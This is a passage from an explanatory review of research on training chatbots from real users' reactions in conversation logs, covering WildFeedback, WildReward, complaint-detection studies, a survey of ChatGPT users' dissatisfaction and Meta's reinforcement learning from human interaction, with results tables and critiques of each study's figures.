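| Qwen 2 | Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 | 24.9 | 36.1 | 29.2 |

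WildFeedback did better than UltraFeedback in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but usually by less than 2.5 points. The exception is Qwen 2 trained on its own replies, where WildFeedback led by 4.3 and 6.9 points. Both datasets improved most of the models by much more than 2.5 points.

The two datasets also contain different requests. WildFeedback's are multi-turn requests from real users, averaging about 930 tokens (pieces of words) in the GPT-4o version, compared with 159 in UltraFeedback. Real requests might make better training material whether or not the user complained. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, which would have required training a model on ordinary WildChat requests.

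On 540 test requests from dissatisfied WildChat users, a judge preferred LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback to the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons, and preferred the UltraFeedback version in 38.8%. The WildFeedback version's win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge also saw a summary of what the user had wanted. The judge agreed with human annotators on 57% of such comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other on 63%.

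### How often users react

Liu and colleagues annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 for the full set of categories, which came from Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

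They found far more feedback than earlier work had. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 users reacted to the first reply in their next message, and from the fifth message on, 85 of 86 messages contained feedback. By contrast, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection. It labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The four estimates for WildChat are hard to reconcile.

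| Study | What it counted | Labelled by | Share with a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | The first 1,000 multi-turn conversations | Mixtral | 48.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | All multi-turn conversations | GPT-4o | At most 12.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | The second user message in 34 conversations | People | 88% |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 follow-up messages | gpt-oss-120b | 18% |

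(The 12.8% adds the conversations with satisfied messages to those with dissatisfied ones, so it counts any conversation with both twice.)

Some of the gap comes from missed reactions, as GPT-4o's low recall suggests, but much of it must come from differing definitions of feedback. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because it implies that the first plot fell short. Peng and colleagues count a related follow-up question as positive, because they take it as a sign that the user is engaged. The same message could therefore lead to a reply being rewarded when training one model and penalized when training another.

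### Detecting complaints in whole conversations

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect feedback automatically with GPT-4o-mini, adding worked examples to the instructions. Their prompt was more accurate than the 2024 one, but it detected only 35.9% of the messages with feedback when labeling whole conversations. Its yes-or-no answers were right 41.6% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have been right 67% of the time, because that share of the messages in the test contained feedback.

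In a test with three labels, accuracy was 55.4%. Splitting "feedback" into praise and complaint can't make a detector more accurate, so the two tests must have counted messages differently. Only 30% of the messages that the detector labelled as complaints in the three-way test were complaints according to the annotators. When Liu and colleagues later needed thousands of complaints for training, they relied on automatic labels, so many of the "criticised" replies had probably drawn no criticism. (Some researchers have since trained on follow-up messages without labelling them first.)

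### Praise for replies that should have been refusals

Liu and colleagues found that requests whose replies drew praise were slightly more toxic in both collections. For each collection, they used software to score the toxicity of 1,000 requests whose replies drew praise, 1,000 whose replies drew complaints and 1,000 random ones.

They also scored the requests on seven qualities, such as being specific or requiring technical accuracy. In LMSYS, the average score was 0.31 for random requests, 0.23 for requests whose replies were criticised and 0.18 for requests whose replies were praised. Many requests in the praised group were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a chatbot to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In WildChat, where people used the chatbot for everyday tasks, requests whose replies were praised had the highest average, 0.33 compared with 0.31 for random ones.

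Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were about as common before complaints as before praise, so most complaints were unrelated to refusals. But Peng and colleagues found that a few complaints about refusals can badly distort a reward model.

They trained *WildReward* on about 186,000 replies from WildChat, each with a label from 1 (the user rejected it) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied). They dropped neutral cases, except for some that came close to praise in a conversation on the same topic, which they relabelled as positive. The model is a scorer, so it never sees the user's reaction. For each $k$ from 1 to 3, it estimates the probability that the label $y$ is higher than $k$, and the reward is

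$$R(c,x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid c, x).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Training on ordered labels like these doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on 572 replies that users had complained about even though the chatbot was right to refuse. They then tested a 4-billion-parameter version on pairs of replies where the better one was known.

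| Version of the scorer | Picks the refusal when it should | Picks the helpful answer when it should |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected labels | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

The 572 labels are about 0.3% of the data. Without the correction, the scorer rated an answer above a refusal almost regardless of the request. The measure seems sensitive to other changes, since it also fell to 68.3% when the researchers left out the relabelled neutral cases, which were unrelated to refusals.

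On other tests, *WildReward* was competitive with reward models trained on explicit comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter version outscored all nine models it was compared with on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test designed to catch reward models that favour style over correct content. It scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the next-best model. On the older RewardBench it scored 86.0%, well below the leader's 95.1%. For the same amount of data, it did better when the reactions came from ten times as many users.

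### Rewarding praise and using the complaint

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that someone complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write one set of new replies from the user's request alone. For a second set, it also saw the failed reply and the complaint, and tried to improve on that reply. As a control that involved no user reactions, it answered random requests from scratch.

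They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 conversations for each method. They used Vicuna, which was already a chat model, and Mistral, following the setup of Don-Yehiya and colleagues. As a further comparison, they used KTO to reward the original replies that users had praised and penalise those they had criticised. A GPT-4 judge then scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer questions from WildBench, which draws on the same source as WildChat.

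| Training data | Method | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.01 |
| LMSYS | KTO on praised and criticised replies | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.33 | −18.81 |
| LMSYS | Random requests, answered afresh | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.90 | 49.02 |
| LMSYS | Criticised requests, answered afresh | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.65 | 48.97 |
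| LMSYS | Criticised requests, using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.47 | 41.47 |
| WildChat | KTO on praised and criticised replies | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.29 | 11.72 |
| WildChat | Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| WildChat | Criticised requests, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| WildChat | Criticised requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

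KTO lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both sets of logs, from 26.0 to 21.33 with the LMSYS logs, and barely changed its MT-Bench score. It improved Mistral in every case, though by only 0.2 points on WildBench with the LMSYS logs. This fits the earlier result that a model with little training in conversation gains from almost any chat data.

Choosing requests that had drawn a complaint didn't help reliably. Liu and colleagues write that it improved MT-Bench scores in three of four cases, but the scores they print show an improvement in only two, both for Vicuna. On WildBench, random requests did better every time, sometimes by a very small margin.

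Using the complaint's content raised MT-Bench scores above those for random requests in three of the four cases. For Mistral with WildChat data, the gain of 0.36 is smaller than the variation of 0.44 the paper reports for training runs on random requests. On WildBench, using the complaint gave lower scores than random requests in every case. Mistral trained on WildChat complaints scored 31.80, compared with 56.16 for random requests answered from scratch.

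### Why complaints might hurt

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that learning from complaints might help on easy tasks like those in MT-Bench but not on harder ones like those in WildBench. WildBench questions average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and a language model rated them as more complex. The second is that WildBench users say exactly what they want, and a model that has learned from complaints may follow such instructions less closely because it learned to guess at wishes that users had not expressed.

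The training setup makes the second explanation plausible. GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint when it wrote the new reply, but the trained model had to produce that reply from the original request alone. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards adds that it should be vegan, the model learns to give a vegan recipe to someone who hasn't asked for one. Shi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving their models a rejected reply to contrast with the preferred one, but they also trained on replies that reflected wishes the user had expressed only later.

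When GPT-4o-mini used the complaint, it also saw the failed reply from a weaker chatbot, which it never saw when answering afresh. It may have stayed too close to that reply, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the complaint from the harm of seeing a poor first draft.

Before training anything, Liu and colleagues had used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new reply. On LMSYS, the reply written with the complaint won only 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint, so these replies did respond to the complaint but were no better overall. On WildChat the figures were 9% and 44%.

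They also tested whether a chatbot's next reply after a complaint is better than the first. When given the complaint, the reward model preferred the later reply in 58% of LMSYS cases and 74% of WildChat cases. Most of the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a fairly weak model. Always treating the later reply as the preferred one would therefore mislabel many pairs, at least by this measure.

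### What the stronger model contributes

Most of the improvement in the table comes from GPT-4o-mini. On random requests, the reward model preferred its replies to the original ones 88% of the time, and training Mistral to imitate them, without using any user reactions, raised its WildBench score from −19.01 to 56.16. The effect of user reactions can only be measured by comparing methods that learn from GPT-4o-mini's replies. KTO learned from the original replies, which came mostly from older and weaker chatbots, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether praise and complaints are useful.

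Complaints also add less when the teacher model is strong. The user was complaining about a mistake by Vicuna or an early GPT model, and GPT-4o-mini might well have avoided it without being told. Liu and colleagues chose this setup because logs of conversations with newer models weren't available and older models are poor at using feedback. When a developer instead trains a model on complaints about its own replies, the complaints point to mistakes that the model really makes.

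The 2026 repair experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, described in the first section, make a fairer comparison because the model's input included the faulty reply whether or not it also included the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each repair had fixed the problem.

| Faulty replies | Model making the repair | Fixed with the complaint | Fixed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
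| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 77.9% | 42.7% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 53% | 26% |

The complaint helped in every case, and it helped the weaker model more. Even a complaint that didn't specify the problem raised the share of planted errors fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. A language model that knew the answer wrote the complaints about planted errors, so they were clearer than most real ones. Human annotators agreed well with the checks on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but only weakly with the checks on real conversations.

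Overall, however, when Gemini repaired planted errors, the judge preferred the version made without the complaint in 37.8% of cases and the version made with it in 27.2%, even though the complaint led to more fixes. Repairs made without a complaint more often changed style, while those made with one more often changed content. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that automatic judges undervalue what users contribute, and that this explains why Liu and colleagues saw so little benefit.

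That could explain the reward model's low scores for replies written with a complaint. It is a weaker explanation for the training results, because the same GPT-4 judge scored both benchmarks and the complaints helped on MT-Bench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the advantage of complaints to carry over to training, but they tested it only on repairs to single replies.

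## What users report about their own dissatisfaction

In the studies of LMSYS and WildChat, annotators or language models decided which messages were complaints, so they could only count the dissatisfaction they could see. To find out how much they missed, someone has to ask the users. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, did this with people who used ChatGPT for practical tasks. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied sentiment in Alexa conversations. From here on, the name means the ChatGPT team.)

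Researchers recruited 107 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant searched the last 30 days of their ChatGPT history for conversations with disappointing replies and shared them. They selected each disappointing reply, rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10, and chose one or more reasons from a list of seven. They also identified the later message in which they had tried to fix the problem and rated how well it had worked, or explained why there was no such message.

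Participants earned £6 for two conversations, each with at least one marked reply, and £0.75 for every further marked reply, so they had a reason to mark replies that had barely bothered them. Two of the researchers read all the data and removed cases they found unconvincing. They also removed conversations that participants remembered poorly, had held for fun, or had held with any model other than GPT-3.5. This left 377 marked replies from 94 people.

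### What disappointed users and what they did next

| Reason for dissatisfaction | Times chosen | Share | Average severity (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 168 | 32.2% | 5.6 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 107 | 20.5% | 5.1 |
| Wrong format, length or tone | 106 | 20.3% | 6.1 |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent | 83 | 15.9% | 6.5 |
| Unclear reasoning | 27 | 5.2% | 4.8 |
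| Refused to answer | 27 | 5.2% | 6.4 |
| Harmful or biased | 4 | 0.8% | 6.3 |

Inaccurate replies upset users most, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with replies that were too general.

Kim and colleagues then sorted what users had done about each disappointing reply. One message could fall into several groups.

| What the user did | Share | How well it worked (1 to 10) |
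|---|---|---|
| Added detail, context or a condition, such as "make it shorter" | 38.4% | 6.0 |
| Did nothing to fix the problem | 34.4% | – |
| Pointed out or corrected an error, or asked "Are you sure?" | 15.3% | 4.2 |
| Repeated the request or asked for "more" or "another" | 9.4% | 4.0 |
| Changed the task or split it up | 2.5% | 5.2 |

Most people reading the log would see only the 15.3% in the third row as complaints. The largest group added instructions, which a reader could easily mistake for the next step of the task. In 34.4% of cases the user did not try to fix the reply, and either left or carried on with something else. The average participant did not try to fix 47% of their disappointing replies. This figure is higher than the overall 34.4% because people who marked many replies tried to fix them more often.

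The true share of disappointments that users didn't voice may be even higher, since people probably remember the replies they argued with better than the ones they let pass. Users were most likely to give up after a refusal, a harmful or biased reply, or one whose reasoning they couldn't follow. One participant ended the conversation because they saw no common understanding and didn't want to explain themselves again. A rule that relies on complaints would therefore miss many users who were unhappy with a refusal.

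Participants who rated their own knowledge of language models as high pointed out errors in 18.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% for those who rated it as low. The less knowledgeable users more often just repeated the request (14.5% against 6.1%). When every participant is weighted equally, the rates of pointing out errors are closer, at 12% and 8%, but a scorer trained on corrections would still learn somewhat more from knowledgeable users.

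Kim and colleagues' figures for how often users solved their problems are inconsistent. Users tried to fix about 66% of their problems. Kim and colleagues write that users solved 58% of those and 28% of all their problems, but 58% of 66% is 38%. The 28% would be right if 58% were the share of problems that users tried to fix but didn't solve. On either reading, most of the problems went unsolved.

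### Looking for dissatisfaction in the next message

Saito and colleagues used the English conversations from this dataset to test whether a model could detect what the users had reported. They labelled a user's message as dissatisfied if it came directly after a reply that the user had marked, and as not dissatisfied otherwise. Their final data has 107 conversations and 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8%) followed a marked reply.

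The analysis excluded 50 of the 157 conversations because they ended right after a reply the participant had marked as disappointing, which left no next message to read. So almost a third of the conversations contained a disappointment that no method relying on the next message could detect. Participants had chosen the conversations because they were disappointing, so the data can't show how often satisfied users also leave without sending another message.

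Even when dissatisfied users write back, their messages may not show their dissatisfaction. *ユーザ発話を用いたシステム応答に対する不満検出* (2026), the team's shorter Japanese paper on the same data, which was not peer-reviewed, gives an example in which a chatbot offers a shorter way to write some code. One dissatisfied reaction is "It's longer than the original," which states the problem, and the other is "Ok, thank you," which doesn't.

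### Why 17.8% is the chance level

A detector that called every message satisfied would be right 82.2% of the time and find nothing. Saito and colleagues therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The detector gives each message a score, and a cut-off decides which messages to flag. A strict cut-off flags few messages, usually with high precision and low recall. Lowering it raises recall, and precision usually falls. The curve shows precision at every level of recall, and the area under it is approximately

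$$\sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n,$$

where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are precision and recall after flagging the $n$ highest-scoring messages. Only messages that really are dissatisfied raise recall, so the sum is the average of the precision at each point where the detector finds another one.

Suppose that 2 of 10 messages are dissatisfied and a detector ranks them first and fifth. Precision is 1/1 at the first of these messages and 2/5 at the second, so the area under the precision-recall curve is $(1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7$. A perfect detector scores 1. If the scores are random, the flagged messages will contain about the same share of dissatisfied ones as the whole collection, so precision stays near 17.8% at every level of recall, and so does the area.

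### The reply alone did almost as well

Saito and colleagues gave their detectors four inputs. They fine-tuned two small versions of the language model BERT, and asked GPT-5.1 to judge messages without training it on the data, giving it either no examples or two. They also used anomaly detection, which looks for messages unlike the rest. They turned each text into an embedding for this, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. One such method, the local outlier factor, gives a text a high score if it sits in a much emptier area than its neighbours.

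The table shows AUPRC in percent, averaged over five random divisions of the data, with the standard deviation.

| Detector | Reply only | Next message only | Reply and next message | Next message and the user's previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 32.0 ± 6.9 | 33.1 ± 2.7 | 33.0 ± 6.3 | 33.2 ± 3.1 |
| BERT-mini | 31.1 ± 6.2 | 30.9 ± 2.9 | 30.3 ± 7.3 | 26.4 ± 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 ± 2.4 | 25.9 ± 2.5 | 19.9 ± 0.7 | 23.7 ± 2.0 |
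| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9 ± 1.1 | 26.1 ± 2.8 | 20.7 ± 0.9 | 26.0 ± 3.1 |
| Outlier factor, OpenAI embeddings | 26.2 ± 1.2 | 20.0 ± 2.1 | 27.5 ± 2.5 | 32.8 ± 4.6 |
| Outlier factor, BERT embeddings | 24.3 ± 2.0 | 21.2 ± 4.2 | 25.5 ± 4.2 | 22.0 ± 3.4 |

The best scores are about 33%, which is well above chance but far from reliable. BERT-small reached 32.0% without the user's next message and 33.1% with only that message, and combining the two inputs did no better. The next message therefore added almost nothing for this model. On FITS, by contrast, where workers had to explain every bad mark in writing, the next message raised the balanced accuracy of JUICER's classifier from about 75% to 95%.

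GPT-5.1 did learn something from the reaction. It was close to chance when it saw only the reply and scored about 26% when it saw only the next message. The measure also puts GPT-5.1 at a disadvantage. The instructions asked it for a plain yes or no, so it couldn't rank messages by how likely they were to be dissatisfied. The Japanese paper reports that it had a precision of 40.2% and a recall of 35.9% with no examples. A detector that answers only yes or no, with those figures, would have an AUPRC of about

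$$0.359 \times 0.402 + 0.641 \times 0.178 = 0.258,$$

which is almost exactly the reported 25.9%.

Precision and recall better show how these detectors would perform in practice. Out of 1,000 messages, 178 of them from dissatisfied users, GPT-5.1 would flag about 159, 64 of them correctly. BERT-small, with a precision of 23.6% and a recall of 76.4%, would flag about 576, 136 of them correctly. The Japanese paper compares BERT-small's F1 score of 35.7% with 17.8% for random guessing, but flagging every message would score 30.2%.

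All the models recognised "still combo doesn't clear after clicking no-mole" as dissatisfied, probably because of "still" and "doesn't". They all missed the dissatisfaction behind "something with fire swan phrase", which gives no hint of how the user felt. They also wrongly flagged "print all js", a plain command from a user who had not marked the previous reply as unsatisfactory.

### Topic changes and false alarms

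Adding the reply made GPT-5.1 worse at judging the next message. With two examples, its recall rose from 36.4% to 54.1%, but its precision fell from 40.3% to 23.1%. That means it flagged about 2.6 times as many messages, and most of the extra ones were false alarms.

One of them was the line of code from the first section, which a user pasted after an explanation of a search function. GPT-5.1 made this mistake only when it also saw the explanation.

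Some systems nevertheless treat a change of subject as a bad sign. *TRACE* (2026), which searches the logs of AI agents for failures, counts an abrupt change of topic as a hint that the user has given up. It also treats an abruptly ended session as explicit dissatisfaction, like a thumbs-down. Users do sometimes give up this way, but in Kim and colleagues' data they switched to another topic or task to get round a problem in only 7 cases (1.4%). The real number of topic changes after a problem is probably higher, because users who dropped the problem and asked about something else would be in the "did nothing" group.

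### Why "SHORTER" needs the previous message

One user asked ChatGPT, in capitals, to write an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, then replied "SHORTER" to the result. The user had marked the bio as dissatisfying, so the reply reflected dissatisfaction and was not just a routine follow-up.

A detector can infer very little from the word alone. Read after the user's earlier request for a bio, it is clearly a request for the same text in a different form. The outlier method with OpenAI embeddings improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when its input also included the user's previous message.

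Saito and colleagues found that 30 dissatisfied messages stood out more clearly when the input included the previous message. These averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for the 24 that stood out under all three inputs containing the next message. The 30 also differed more in style from the user's previous message, which they interpret as a change in behaviour that reveals the user's dissatisfaction. Part of this difference in style may come from length, though, because they measured a message's style by averaging over its words, and an average over one or two words varies more than one over thirty.

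The anomaly detector misses dissatisfied users whose writing style doesn't change. One user asked ChatGPT for unusual uses for a brick, then wrote "10 more" and, after a reply they marked as dissatisfying, "5 more". The two messages were so alike that the detector found no anomaly. BERT and GPT-5.1 classify each case directly instead of looking for outliers, and this approach did detect the dissatisfaction.

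### A small dataset and overlapping conversations

Saito and colleagues tested on 30% of the data each time, or about 247 messages, of which about 44 were dissatisfied. Scores varied a lot depending on how the data was divided. For BERT-small with the reply alone, the standard deviation was 6.9 points, about six times the 1.1-point gap between its scores with the reply and with the next message. The experiment therefore can't show which input is better for this model.

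Messages from the same conversation could also end up in both the training and the test data. Saito and colleagues argue that this causes little direct leakage, because each input contains at most one earlier message. But someone struggling with a broken script may mark several replies in a row, and a model trained on four of them could recognise the fifth by its subject. This would raise the fine-tuned models' scores but not GPT-5.1's, which might be one reason BERT-small did so much better with the reply alone. Keeping all of a conversation's messages in the same part of the data would remove the problem, and Saito and colleagues suggest doing so once there is more data.

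The benefit of the user's previous message may also be limited to English. Saito and colleagues ran the outlier method on 20 Polish, 6 Spanish and 26 Japanese conversations. In all three languages, adding the previous message helped little or lowered the scores, while adding the reply raised them. In Polish, with OpenAI embeddings, the score was 15.9% from the next message alone and 37.5% with the reply, compared with 13.2% by chance. These collections are very small, and the Spanish one contains only 6 dissatisfied messages.

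The English conversations were all with GPT-3.5, so users of newer models may be dissatisfied for different reasons. Kim and colleagues expect inaccurate answers to become rarer as models improve, but to annoy people more when they occur.

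## Meta's reinforcement learning from user conversations

In Kim and colleagues' data, users most often responded to a disappointing ChatGPT reply by adding an instruction or some detail, such as "make it shorter". In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, treat messages like this as feedback and use them to rewrite the previous reply. They also built a second method for requests that drew no feedback, in which a reward model scores candidate replies against a "persona", a summary of what the user seems to like.

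Meta's researchers call the approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, but both methods train on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation, as WildFeedback did. The trained models beat the model they started from by a wide margin, though versions that ignored users' replies achieved most of the same gain.

### Sorting the messages in WildChat

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each later message in a WildChat conversation with the user's first request and sort it into one of four groups. The table's last column leaves out first requests because they can't be reactions to anything.

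| Kind of message | Example | Share of all user messages | Share of later messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | – | 27.1% | – |
| New request | "teach me speak english", after a question about talking to a girl | 40.4% | 55.4% |
| New attempt with feedback | "i said 2000 + word" | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| New attempt without feedback | "give me 20 more" | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 1.3% | 1.7% |

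Jin and colleagues counted more than a third of later messages as feedback on a reply that needed another attempt, and their figure rises to 83% after the fifth turn. Peng and colleagues found negative feedback in only 17% of follow-ups from the same collection.

Jin and colleagues define feedback broadly. GPT-4o saw only the user's two messages, not the reply between them, so it could not check whether the reply was at fault. In one example, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a particular world, gets an answer, and then asks how different social classes there see it. GPT-4o labelled the second question as feedback. Jin and colleagues defend the label by saying that the question reveals a perspective the user values, but a user who liked the first answer and wanted to know more could just as well have asked it.

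### Rewriting the earlier reply

A user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay on how political ideologies influence modern political thinking complained, "i said 2000 + word". The first method turns this complaint into training data in four steps.

1. GPT-4o labels the message as a new attempt with feedback.
2. The model that will later be trained reads the essay and the complaint and revises the essay. Its instructions tell it not to make the reply much longer unless the user asked for that, to stay within safety guidelines whatever the user wants, and not to mention the feedback.
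3. Filters, which include a reward model, decide whether to keep the revision.
4. If they keep it, the revised essay becomes the preferred reply and the original becomes the rejected one. Both count as answers to the first request, so the complaint itself drops out of the training example.

The training example also includes the persona, a list of up to five points about how the user prefers the assistant to respond. A language model writes this list from the user's messages. Training minimises the same loss as for WildFeedback, but both the model being trained and the fixed copy of it from before training also receive the persona as input.

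When a model learns from complaints, it has to satisfy wishes the user had not yet expressed, and the persona partly solves this problem. This user had asked for 2,000 words, not "2000 +". Without a persona, the model would learn to overshoot the limit for everyone, but a persona that mentions a taste for long essays can let it learn to do so for this user. Whether the persona includes the relevant wish depends on the user's history. Jin and colleagues don't say whether the persona used in training leaves out the conversation that the pair came from. If it doesn't, the persona may include information from the complaint, which would make training easier than real use, where the user hasn't complained yet.

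### Complaints about replies that ChatGPT wrote

Jin and colleagues set aside a fifth of WildChat for testing. From the rest, they removed conversations that were not in English, had more than 10 turns or contained a common template for writing image prompts. They kept users with between 3 and 100 conversations, because fewer than 3 give little information about a person and more than 100 often come from a program. A language model then identified users who gave meaningful feedback. The training data for the rewrites came from 1,268 people.

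The users had been talking to ChatGPT, and Jin and colleagues did not want to train on its text. They kept the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 8-billion-parameter Meta model they were training, write new replies to fit the surrounding conversation. Every complaint in the training data is therefore about a ChatGPT reply that the data doesn't contain.

This could badly damage the signal. The user who complained about the essay's length had read ChatGPT's essay. If Llama's essay is longer, the complaint is wrong, and if it is much shorter, the complaint is right only by luck. General wishes, such as "make them creative", should still apply after the swap more often than corrections of a particular mistake. Llama may also have written a reply that fits the complaint if it saw the user's next message, but Jin and colleagues describe what it saw only as "surrounding context".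 A company that trains on its own chatbot's logs wouldn't have this problem.

### Scoring replies against a persona

In the second method, which doesn't need the user's next message, the model writes 64 candidate replies to a request. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores each one given the conversation and the persona. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred reply and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected reply. As training goes on, the updated model writes new candidates.

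Suppose a user's past messages show that they like figures and concrete evidence, and they now ask whether it is worth insulating their loft. Here are three candidates with invented scores:

| Candidate | Score without persona | Score with persona |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly overview of the benefits | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| An answer with costs and yearly savings | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| "Yes, usually" | 0.5 | 0.9 |

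With the persona, the model learns to prefer the answer with figures to "Yes, usually", whereas without it the friendly overview would be the preferred reply. Neither pair compares the overview to the answer with figures, so the model learns this user's taste only indirectly.

Users' reactions matter here only as far as they shape the persona, which also draws on ordinary requests. Jin and colleagues classified the personas of 5,000 WildChat users and found that they differed more on expertise and length than on tone and structure. About 60% seemed to want expert-level answers and 24% answers for beginners, while 50% wanted expansive answers and 36% concise ones. But 84.5% wanted a serious tone and only 4.9% a casual one, and 77.1% wanted a clear structure. A model that learned the majority preference on tone and structure would therefore suit most users.

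### Personalisation and instruction following

The main test used 100 WildChat users with at least 10 conversations each. Jin and colleagues held out each user's last five conversations and used the earlier ones as history. At every turn of the held-out conversations, the model being tested wrote a reply, and OpenAI's o3 compared it with ChatGPT's original reply. The o3 model judged which reply suited the persona better, which followed the request better, and which the user would prefer overall.

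There were two main comparison models. The first went through the same steps as the rewriting method, except that it trained on new replies written from scratch, without access to the old reply or the user's feedback. The second used a reward model that did not see the persona. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won against ChatGPT. In the columns marked "+ persona", the tested model also received a persona written from the user's history.

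| Training | Suits the user | + persona | Follows the request | + persona | Overall | + persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Replies from scratch | 52.5 | 54.6 | 41.3 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Rewrites guided by follow-ups | 54.6 | 62.5 | 45.5 | 44.5 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Reward without persona | 52.7 | 54.2 | 43.3 | 42.8 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Reward with persona | 61.0 | 62.3 | 46.8 | 44.7 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

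Without a persona at test time, training on guided rewrites raised the overall score by 19.5 points. Training on replies written from scratch raised it by 13.8, so about 70% of the gain needed no user feedback. The remaining 5.7 points are the best estimate of what users' follow-ups added. With a persona, the difference was 7.6 points.

The follow-ups helped most with first requests, where the model trained on guided rewrites won 57.0% of comparisons and the one trained on replies from scratch won 47.2%. In later turns, the figures were 49.9% and 45.9%. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned to give people what they would otherwise have had to ask for in a second message.

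Every version of the model followed requests slightly less well when given the persona. The model trained on persona-based rewards scored 61.0 for suiting the user even when it had no persona to read, 8.3 points more than the one trained on generic rewards. It had not seen the user's history, so it may have picked up hints from the current conversation or learned the serious, well-structured style that most personas ask for.

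### General benchmarks

Jin and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These benchmarks use general questions with no user history.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama) | 20.9 | 21.8 | 21.3 |
| Replies from scratch | 34.7 | 31.0 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by follow-ups | 35.2 | 38.5 | 51.2 |
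| Reward without persona | 77.0 | 73.3 | 64.4 |
| Reward with persona | 77.9 | 83.4 | 64.3 |

Using the users' follow-ups raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score by 0.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 1.2. These gains are small, but Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints lowered scores on hard prompts. The methods that rank many candidates with a reward model did far better than either rewriting method. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' hard single questions, which are unlike WildChat's conversations. The persona raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval score by 10.1 points but the length-adjusted score by only 0.9, so most of the extra wins probably came from longer replies.

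### Why the rewrites needed a filter

Without filters, training on guided rewrites raised the score by only 2.5 points on the WildChat test and 3.3 on the benchmarks. With filters, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7. (Their own tables imply about 22 points for both, but the contrast is just as large.)

The first filter drops any rewrite that the reward model scores lower than the original reply. The second comes from RIP, a published method for finding good training prompts. This filter keeps a pair only if the rejected reply has a length of at least 1,878 (no unit is given), scores at least −1, and scores no more than 1 point below the preferred reply. The reasoning is that unclear prompts tend to produce short replies, and that a large gap in scores often means the prompt could be read in several ways.

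Suppose an original reply scores −0.4. If the rewrite scores 0.3, the pair is kept. If the follow-up made the reply worse and the rewrite scores −0.9, the pair is discarded. A pair whose rewrite scores 1.1 is also discarded because the gap of 1.5 is too large, even though that user's message led to the biggest improvement. Complaints about refusals tend to be short, so the length rule probably also removes most of them. That would help with the justified refusals that distorted Peng and colleagues' reward model, though Jin and colleagues don't discuss this.

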